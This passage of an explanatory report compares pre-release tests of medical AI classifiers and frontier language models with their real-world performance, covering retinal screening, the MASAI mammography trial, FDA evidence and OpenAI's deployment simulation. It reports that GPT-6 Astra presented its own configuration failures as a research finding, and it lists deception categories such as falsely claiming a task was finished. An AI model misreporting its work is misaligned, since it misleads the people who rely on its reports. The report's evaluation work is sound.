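Sensitivity hardly changed. The share of healthy cases with a false alarm rose from 2.4% to 4.6%. Part of that rise may come from counting patients instead of images, because a patient with two photographed eyes has two chances of a false alarm.

The confidence intervals are wide for a study of 7,651 patients, so the accuracy figures probably come from only a sample of them. The interval for sensitivity, 87.1% to 95.0%, is about what 200 patients with the disease would give, and the interval for specificity is about what 1,000 healthy patients would give. The study also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed at all and people already diagnosed with severe disease.

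Even so, the classifier's accuracy largely held up in the study at the nine Thai primary care sites, where it detected more disease than the specialists who checked its work. Google's later monitoring in India also found high accuracy. These results contradict the popular account of the Thai project. Engadget's headline said the AI fell short in real-life tests, and a 2023 journal article, *A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*, states that the tool "actually reduced quality of care". Both rely on the observations in the eleven clinics, which did not measure diagnostic accuracy or patients' health. The trouble in Thailand came from dim rooms, slow connections and the rule for refused images.

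The project has not been proven a success. The nine sites referred 31.5% of patients, for retinopathy, ungradable images or poor eyesight, although earlier Thai studies had estimated that only about 6% of people with diabetes had sight-threatening retinopathy. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the expected benefits, such as more patients following referral advice, "implied but unproven". They add that a referral does little good if the local health system has no specialist to see the patient.

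### Several products on the same Indian patients

The Thai classifier had already done well on Thai photographs before any clinic used it, but a health service that buys a commercial product often has no such evidence. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited five companies to have their retinal classifiers tested at public clinics in and around Chandigarh, in north India. An optometrist photographed 250 people with diabetes, with a low-cost camera and without drops to widen the pupils. One company declined. Another company's product, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), left the study after an interim analysis found that its specificity was low. The paper's abstract describes this as a withdrawal by the company, and the main text as an exclusion.

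The other three products gave very different results for the same eyes. An ophthalmologist found retinopathy in 133 of 484 gradable eyes. One product reported it in 446 of all 500 eyes, with 97.7% sensitivity and about 14% specificity, so a clinic that relied on it would refer nearly everyone. Another detected only 59.7% of the diseased eyes. AI-3, the product the researchers chose, was the best of the three overall, with 68.4% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity, but it missed 42 of the 133 diseased eyes.

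Since every product graded the same patients, differences between patients can't explain the spread. Different operating thresholds may explain part of it, especially for the product that flagged almost everything. The ophthalmologist's grades are also uncertain, because for at least 56 of the 250 patients the study's two human graders disagreed about whether disease was present. But plausible errors in the human grades couldn't raise a specificity of 14% to a usable level. Testing on 250 local patients was enough to rule out two products before anyone relied on them.

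### Interchanged figures in the clinic phase

The company behind AI-3 then spent four months changing it, partly so that it could grade disease severity and detect swelling in the centre of the retina. The changed version therefore differed from the one the researchers had tested. From February to June 2022, a health-service optometrist used the changed version on 343 patients at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab.

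Duggal and colleagues report that AI-3's sensitivity for retinopathy rose to 99.6% and its specificity fell to 64.7%. They suggest that retraining caused the rise and that cataracts, which cloud the lens, contributed to the fall. The paper's own counts rule out both figures. AI-3 flagged 124 eyes, and the graders found disease in 189. Even if every flag was correct, its sensitivity would be only 66%. A specificity of 64.7% would require about 160 false alarms, which is more than the total number of eyes flagged.

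The two figures seem to have been swapped, and so do the two predictive values. The graders could judge 636 of the 686 eyes, and the paper reports disease in 28.9% of those, which is 184 eyes. (The stated count of 189 would be 29.7%.) With 184 diseased eyes, all four published numbers fit exactly if the labels in each pair are swapped.

| Measure | As published | From the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.6% | 119 of 184 (64.7%) |
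| Specificity | 64.7% | 450 of 452 (99.6%) |
| Flagged eyes that are diseased | 87.4% | 119 of 121 (98.3%) |
| Cleared eyes that are healthy | 98.3% | 450 of 515 (87.4%) |

AI-3 missed more than a third of the eyes with any retinopathy, about the same share as in the earlier test. It did better on disease serious enough for a referral, catching 86 of 109 eyes, but it found only 9 of the 34 eyes with swelling in the centre of the retina. A health official who read only the abstract would think the product missed almost nothing.

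AI-3 also made the opposite error to the Thai classifier, accepting images that human graders could not judge. The graders found 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts, and AI-3 accepted 46 of the 50. By the reconstruction in the table, it flagged only three of these eyes among its 124 flags, so it reported "no retinopathy" for about 43 eyes that a human could not judge. The Thai classifier's refusals sent patients on unnecessary journeys, whereas these patients were not sent to an eye doctor and had no reason to think they needed one, even though a cataract dense enough to spoil the photograph is itself a reason to go.

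Better photographs reduce both errors. Early in the project, uncontrolled light and power failures made 26% of images ungradable. The researchers sealed the examination room windows and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes so their pupils widened naturally. These changes, along with sturdier equipment and training for the optometrists, cut the share of ungradable images to between 4% and 7%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

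After the screening, the clinic referred 64 patients. A month later, the researchers phoned them all and reached 28, of whom nine had followed the advice. The paper says all nine visited an ophthalmologist, but its breakdown shows that five went to places without eye care. The nine are 14% of those referred, which is a minimum because some of the 36 patients who weren't reached may also have gone. Among the 19 who had not gone, the most common reason was the harvest, which 11 gave.

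### Classifier, input process and care pathway

These studies contain three kinds of failure. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong answer for a usable image, as AI-3 did for about a fifth of the eyes that needed referral. The input process fails when the clinic can't supply usable images, can't send them, or can't reliably tell good images from bad. The care pathway fails when a correct answer doesn't lead to treatment.

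A benchmark of stored images with reliable diagnoses can detect the first kind if the images resemble the clinic's. The test near Chandigarh detected it in three products, and the Thai test correctly predicted that the classifier would be accurate.

A test on stored images can detect only some of the problems caused by poor images and slow uploads. If researchers keep the ungradable images, they can measure how often a program rejects good images or accepts bad ones. Such a test would have exposed AI-3's tendency to accept nearly everything. But researchers can't use stored images to determine how many bad images nurses will take in a busy, dimly lit clinic, or how long uploads will take. Excluding ungradable images makes the test misleading because it rewards refusal. A developer can raise the quality standard until only the clearest images remain, which will probably improve measured accuracy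 while leaving more patients without an answer.

A benchmark can't detect the third kind, since it has no patients who might miss an appointment because of the harvest. The Punjab clinic lost most people this way. If AI-3's 79% sensitivity for referable disease and the 14% attendance rate applied to patients generally, about 11 in every 100 people with such disease would follow up. A perfect classifier would raise that to 14, while doubling attendance with the same classifier would raise it to 22.

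### Trials of faster answers

A randomised trial in Rwanda tested whether a faster answer leads more patients to seek care. Onyeze, Sartawi and Nayyer (2025) describe it in *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review that found only six eligible studies from low- and middle-income countries. The trial included 275 people whom a classifier had flagged. Half learned the result at once, and the others waited three to five days for a human grader. In the first group, 51.5% followed the referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. Because the classifier had flagged everyone in both groups, its accuracy can't explain the difference. The p-value was 0.048, so the evidence is not strong.

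A larger trial in Tanzania, published in 2026, supports the same conclusion. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that the trial included 2,378 people at screening programmes across 24 hospitals. For half of them, a classifier read their photographs, and they received their results and face-to-face counselling immediately. For the other half, a health worker at a nearby hospital read the photographs, and they received their results and counselling by phone weeks later. Among people who needed a referral, 35.9% of the first group and 18.2% of the second attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days in the first group and 36.9 days in the second.

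The choice of outcome makes this result more informative than a measure of accuracy. According to the trial registration, as copied by MedPath, certified graders in the United Kingdom decided which patients in both groups needed referral. A patient whom the classifier wrongly cleared therefore still counted as needing referral, and would normally be recorded as not attending. A very inaccurate classifier would have lowered the attendance rate however good the counselling was.

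The trial can't separate the effect of the classifier from the effects of speed and personal advice, because the first group received all three. Human graders on site might have achieved the same, but Tanzania has too few of them, which is the reason for using a classifier. Almost two thirds of the people who needed a specialist still did not see one within eight weeks. Attendance is only a step towards saving sight, and evidence about health outcomes is scarce. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* measured them.

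*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) describes a planned stepped-wedge trial, in which sites start using an AI program at different, randomly chosen times.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Breast screening has provided the strongest evidence in favour of an image classifier in routine use. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The AI group required 44% fewer readings.

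The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), gives the results after two years.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
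| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided before the trial that AI-supported reading would count as no worse than standard reading if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed by a small margin. There were 82 interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 with standard reading, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.41), but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction that the trial demonstrated.

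The higher sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI support than without it (338 versus 262), while interval cancers fell by only 11. Without AI support, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating them would be a harm of the method. Longer follow-up could show how many belong to each group.

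The trial is more credible than the retrospective tests for several reasons. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of women, so a change in the population or the machines during the trial would have affected both equally. The researchers followed women whom screening had cleared, so they could count cancers that both the program and the radiologists had missed. Studies of cervical screening in Zambia and tuberculosis screening in Uganda lacked this information. The trial also measured the whole process, including radiologists who could overrule the program or trust it too much.

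Safeguards limited the possible harm while the result was unknown. At least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those without it. This was enough to show that detection had not declined.

The setting was also favourable. The developers had trained and tested the program on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, and Sweden has an organised screening service that can recall women and treat them. All the trial sites were in Sweden, used the same program and type of mammography machine, and had moderately to highly experienced radiologists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona,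 praises the trial's design but says these conditions limit how widely the results apply.

Randomisation can't remove those limits, because it makes the two groups comparable with each other but not with women elsewhere. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that it is fairly easy to start, since in principle a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of a different program, made by Google, suggests that more is necessary. The program did well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but a trial run at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift, and the operating threshold needed recalibration.

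## Local checks and monitoring after release

Researchers found that the British breast-screening sites needed a new operating threshold by running the program on the sites' own patients. Any clinic can run the same test before it starts using a program, and has reason to repeat it later because cameras, patients and software keep changing. Some checks need expensive expert diagnoses, while others need only the images and records the clinic already has but reveal less about the program's errors.

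### Testing a program before its first patient

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested Transpara, a commercial program that rates mammograms as low, intermediate or high risk, before its radiologists started using it. By the maker's benchmarks, the program should rate more than 90% of the cancers that radiologists find at screening as intermediate or high risk. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), it rated 73% of 200 such cancers as high risk and 19% as intermediate, or 92% in total.

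With 200 cases, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true figure could be below 90% despite the apparent pass. The program also marks where it suspects cancer, and it gave both an elevated rating and the right location in only about 80% of cases. A radiologist directed to the wrong part of the breast may dismiss a correct warning. In a separate group of 200 cancers that radiologists had not flagged at screening, the program rated 36% as high risk.

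An acceptance test like this can reveal a badly set threshold or a camera that the program handles poorly. Hospitals can also run the program in silent mode, recording its answers on arriving patients without showing them to staff. This tests the program on the blurred and badly lit images that stored collections often lack. Neither test can show how staff will respond to the program's answers or detect later changes.

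### Regular samples in Tamil Nadu

The best published example of monitoring after release comes from Aravind Eye Hospitals in Tamil Nadu, southern India, which used Google's retinal classifier to screen more than 600,000 people with diabetes. About once a quarter, the monitoring team drew roughly 400 images at random from everywhere the classifier was used, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. Brant and colleagues analysed the 4,537 of these images that came from Aravind, one per patient, taken at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

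For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The classifier underestimated four severe cases, rating all of them as moderate. Because the screening programme refers everyone with at least moderate disease, none of the 146 patients with severe disease would have gone without a referral.

Finding no missed referrals among 146 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%, by the rule of three. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019, so a 2% rate would mean about 450 missed. When the researchers also counted diabetic macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina that also threatens sight, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease did not get a referral. If the sample is typical, that is more than 2,000 of the 600,000 people screened.

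The accuracy figures cover only gradable images. The classifier judged 20.9% of images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and ungradable images were most common in patients over 60. When every photograph of an eye is ungradable, staff widen the pupil with drops and try again, and they refer the patient if that fails. In the paper's counts, the classifier judged 947 images ungradable and found at least moderate retinopathy in another 674, so at least 36% of the images met a condition for referral, although retakes would have spared some of those patients a referral.

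The researchers also excluded images on which the three graders could not reach a consensus. Those images are probably also hard for the classifier, so the measured accuracy may be too high. Most of the researchers worked for Google, its partner Verily or Aravind. Random sampling gave them little opportunity to choose easy cases, but they decided which images to exclude and whether to publish.

Sampling on this scale gives a good long-run average but can miss a temporary or local failure. A sample of 400 contains about 13 gradable images with severe disease. If sensitivity fell to 80% for one quarter, the sample would still have about a one-in-four chance of containing at most one miss, a result that would be unremarkable even at 97% sensitivity. The average site contributed about 100 images in four and a half years, including about three with severe disease, so this check would be unlikely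 to reveal a faulty camera at a single site. A rise in false alarms would be easier to detect, since each sample has more than 300 gradable images without severe disease.

### Alarms that need no diagnoses

Clinics can track the share of patients a program flags and the share of images it rejects at almost no cost. A jump in the recall rate revealed the effect of the software upgrade on Grampian's mammography machines. Other methods check the images themselves for changes.

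Koch and colleagues tested three such methods on 130,486 retinal images. The most successful trains a second neural network to distinguish the images used to validate a classifier from those arriving at the clinic. If the second network does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two sets must differ. The researchers simulated shifts by changing the mix of patients and also measured the retinal classifier's performance in each patient group. The classifier's overall sensitivity was 0.66.

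| Shift towards | Images needed from each population | Shifts detected | Classifier's sensitivity in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions | 1,000 | 100% | 0.82 |
| White patients | 600 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Latin American patients (the majority in the original data) | 2,500 | nearly 100% | 0.66 |
| One sex | 30,500 | 79% | 0.66 |

The method detected the first two shifts every time, but the classifier had become better at finding the disease in one group and worse in the other. A clinic could not tell from the alarm whether more patients were at risk of a missed diagnosis. In the group where detection improved, the classifier also wrongly flagged 4% of healthy cases, up from 2%. The alarm depends on how different the images look, so it does not measure harm, which depends on how many errors the classifier makes and what those errors do to patients.

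Harm can also occur without an alarm, because concept shift, such as a new diagnostic standard, can leave the images unchanged. The method can miss a real shift when the sample is small, too. It detected a change in image quality only 47% of the time with 50 test images, but 81% of the time with 100.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to build an alarm that responds only to harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, uses underspecification. It generates alternative versions of the network's last layer that also fit the home data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the network's normal answers. It repeats this on many batches of home images to measure how much disagreement is usual. Once the network is in use, D3M makes the same calculation on new, unlabelled images and raises an alarm if disagreement is higher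 than in 90% of the home batches.

On the Camelyon17 pathology slides, where accuracy falls steeply at the new hospital, D3M raised an alarm for 89% of batches of 10 images and 99% of batches of 50. It was much less reliable on heart-disease records from new hospitals. With 50 patients, it detected 69% of the harmful shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points between training runs. In another test, a network that predicted deaths among hospital patients was about as accurate on later records as on the earlier ones it was trained on, and D3M rarely raised a false alarm.

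D3M improves on comparing images, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. If every version of a network relies on the same shortcut, they can all agree on a wrong answer. Even a correct alarm doesn't give the number of missed patients. The sensible response to an alarm is to have experts grade a fresh sample, so alarms are most useful for deciding when to pay for that grading.

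### Incident reports and logs

Staff may notice failures that nobody planned to test for. In August, ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover errors involving AI. Such reporting works well for conspicuous failures, such as a program that stops working or gives an absurd answer, but poorly for missed disease, because a patient wrongly cleared by the program usually goes home without anyone knowing about the error. Calculating a failure rate from the reports also requires knowing how often staff used the program.

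Staff are likely to notice errors that cause frequent alarms, as they did at a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Its intensive care unit used a program that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of every prediction the program made for 212 admissions. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did come in the first hour. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

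The log also showed a more dangerous problem that bedside staff had not seen. When a patient's last laboratory test was many hours old, the program gave a lower risk, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff could report the false alarms because they heard them, but they had no alert to report when the program failed to warn them. Noori and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in clinical care, so most hospitals probably could not repeat this analysis.

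Detecting a failure helps only if someone can act on it. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene. He also doubts that having a doctor review each X-ray gives much protection unless the hospital checks how often doctors catch serious errors.

### Recurring local validation and its cost

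In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose making local checks the main standard of evidence. Each hospital would test a program on its own past cases, run it in silent mode, adjust it using the results and repeat the test at intervals. They argue that researchers often choose external data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the program. A good result on one or two such sets is weak evidence about hundreds of other hospitals. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one favourable validation is never enough.

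The case for recurring local validation is strongest for programs that use information about how a hospital operates. Youssef and colleagues say that if a program that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. Image classifiers depend less on local routines, and some have kept their accuracy in new hospitals, such as the retinal classifier in Thailand and the fracture program in Europe. External validation also lets buyers reject a poor product before paying for local tests. And if every hospital adjusts its own copy, evidence from one copy may not apply to the others. Recurring local validation is therefore more convincing as an addition to external validation than as a replacement.

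The main obstacle is the number of diagnoses needed. To measure a sensitivity of about 95% to within five percentage points, a clinic needs about 73 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 3.7%, it would have to diagnose about 2,000 patients to find them, and at 1% about 7,300. With three graders per image, as in Tamil Nadu, diagnosing 2,000 patients would take 6,000 readings, and the clinic would need to repeat the work at every interval. Checking only flagged patients would take much less work but could not reveal missed disease. Checking a few cleared patients as well adds little, because at 3.7% prevalence and 97% sensitivity only about one cleared patient in 850 has the disease.

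*From bedside to bench* agrees that external validation must be repeated as populations and care change, but adds that validating a tool already in use has its own difficulties. For example, clinics may stop collecting diagnoses for patients the tool clears, as the tuberculosis project in Uganda did.

Clinics with few specialists can reduce the work of checking by pooling samples with clinics that have the same camera and similar patients. They can also send images to graders elsewhere, as the Tamil Nadu study did. Remote grading suits retinal photographs because experts can diagnose most of the disease from the picture. It helps less with cervical precancer or tuberculosis, where the most reliable diagnosis requires tissue or sputum from the patient.

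A small test is still worthwhile because it can rule out a bad product, though it can't establish that a product is good. The test on 250 patients near Chandigarh ruled out two products.

People also disagree about who should do this work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that American healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices based on generative AI. The providers argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. The companies know more about their programs, but they need clinics to supply images and diagnoses from local patients.

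### Evidence and recalls at the FDA

By December 5, 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, about 78% of them for radiology. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for prospective trials of these devices.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
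| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

One reason for the low numbers is the FDA's main route to market, 510(k). Lunde explains that it requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, not that it works in a prospective study. If the older device had little evidence behind it, the new one can reach the market with little evidence too. The other 1,323 devices may still have had retrospective tests, which the table doesn't count, and the search could have missed some trials.

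Recalls give only a rough idea of how many devices fail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), with half of those recalls coming within about 1.2 years of authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 devices had a reported clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This suggests better testing before release would prevent some recalls, although manufacturers who skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways.

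A low recall rate is weak evidence that the remaining devices are accurate, because a recall requires someone to notice a problem, and a gradual loss of sensitivity is easy to miss. These figures also don't show how many recalls resulted from distribution shift rather than ordinary software faults.

### Updates and monitoring rules

Software updates are a further problem because a clinic's test results apply only to the version it tested. The FDA allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes their intended changes and how they will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application for each one. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telemedicine group wants such plans for generative AI devices too.

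These plans let patients benefit from improvements sooner. But Brant and colleagues warn that an update can make a program worse, and the manufacturer's tests may not include a clinic's camera or patients. A cautious clinic would repeat its acceptance test after every update, including updates to its own imaging equipment, which the AI manufacturer's plan may not cover.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA states that many AI devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked hospitals and companies to explain by December 1, 2025 how they detect and respond to a loss of performance, but the request did not set policy. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also asked about monitoring after release. The paper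 received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Koch and colleagues note that manufacturers already have to monitor their devices after release. Few publish what they find, so for most products outsiders can't tell whether accuracy has held up, fallen or never been measured. In 2025, seven years after the FDA cleared the first AI device for diabetic retinopathy, Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large published analysis of any authorised eye-disease AI in use. Because of publication bias, the accuracy they reported in Tamil Nadu may not be typical.

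The FDA has hired ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in American hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse 12 months of real-world data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so if data collection starts only after that, the first full year of results will not be complete until 2028.

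## How well pre-release tests predict the behaviour of frontier models

For a frontier model, the equivalent of external validation is comparing its test results with its behaviour on real work, with real users or after release. In 2026 OpenAI published a direct comparison between forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave and the rates measured after release. Other researchers have compared benchmark scores with performance on office work, in use by members of the public and in a second language.

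### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the output against the requirements it sets for employees. The two models, which nearly tied on the index, tied on these tasks, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

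A month later, the index was a worse guide to how those models' successors would perform. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Their index scores were roughly equal, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers with nearly equal test scores can also perform very differently outside those tests.

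None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The tasks also come from one organisation, so another employer might find a different gap between the two models.

A model can score 65% and still be unable to do two thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employer would have to reject or redo that work, however many other requirements it met. If a model had a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82%, it would do so about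 14% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a moderate difference in average score can become a large difference in usable work.

The Remote Labor Index measures usable work directly. Human evaluators compare a model's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best score at the index's launch was 2.5%. Some of the increase may come from better supporting software, which changed along with the models.

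### Medical advice with real users

A medical chatbot's only information about a patient is what the patient tells it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of 1,298 UK adults run between August and October 2024. Participants read invented medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They then listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

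The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Members of the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
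|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as people with a chatbot, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group. Someone who knew only the models' own scores would have expected the chatbots to help a great deal with naming conditions.

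The transcripts show where the advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the whole scenario, partly because people left out symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 sampled conversations. People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

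Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people, and named the right conditions in different scenarios from those in which real people did. They report symptoms more completely and consistently than a worried person would, so tests that use them leave out unclear descriptions, much as a collection of good retinal photographs leaves out blurred ones.

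All three models are now old, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how today's chatbots perform. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users. The mismatch between simulated and real patients is more relevant. Developers still need to know whether a cheap simulation can replace a trial with people, and the mismatch shows that this one could not.

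### Another language and a smaller model

Clinics with unreliable internet may run a small model on their own computer, and their patients may not speak English. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested five small models and one frontier model on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. They asked each question in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop treatment, which would encourage drug resistance. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for partially correct, 0 for wrong or unusable and −1 for harmful.

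The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Their English scores did not predict which would do best in Hausa. Gemma2 and qwen2.5 both scored 1.83 in English, but in Hausa gemma2 scored 0.67 and qwen2.5 scored −0.33. Two models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size. One of the medical models ran out of time on most of the Hausa questions, and a general model answered some of the Hausa questions in Swahili.

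Gabriel and colleagues conclude that model size, not language, is the obstacle, because the frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The evidence is thin. Service errors interrupted the frontier model's run, and the five small models gave 120 of the study's 128 answers. That leaves eight for the frontier model, or four in each language if evenly split. With no harmful answers among four, its true harmful-answer rate could still be as high as about 53%.

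The evidence that the small models failed is much stronger, because the second rater also gave them a score far below their English scores, 0.18. The frequency of harm is less certain because the raters disagreed about whether an unintelligible answer to an emergency question counts as harmful. The share of harmful answers in Hausa is 38% or 25%, depending on how the researchers resolve these cases.

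Results can also change when a clinic connects the same model to different sources of information. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions under six conditions. The condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy, and the model's family for 9%. These figures exaggerate the importance of the set-up, because in two of the conditions the models received an explanation by a clinician who knew the correct answer. Average accuracy was above 92% in those two conditions and between 73.5% and 78.1% in the other four.

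When a model was given articles from a radiology website, its accuracy was 78.1% with a method that used several steps of searching and reasoning, and 76.0% with a single search. But the share of answers that were both dangerous and confident was also higher with the longer method, at 8.0% compared with 5.7%. A hospital that compared the methods on accuracy alone would choose the one that gave more of these dangerous answers.

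### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation avoids some of these problems by testing an unreleased model on real users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how they did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They start with recent ChatGPT conversations, from which software has removed identifying details. They pick a user's message at random and delete everything after it, and the new model then writes the next reply.

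An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for the kinds already on the list. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories on its list covered harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine covered deception, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

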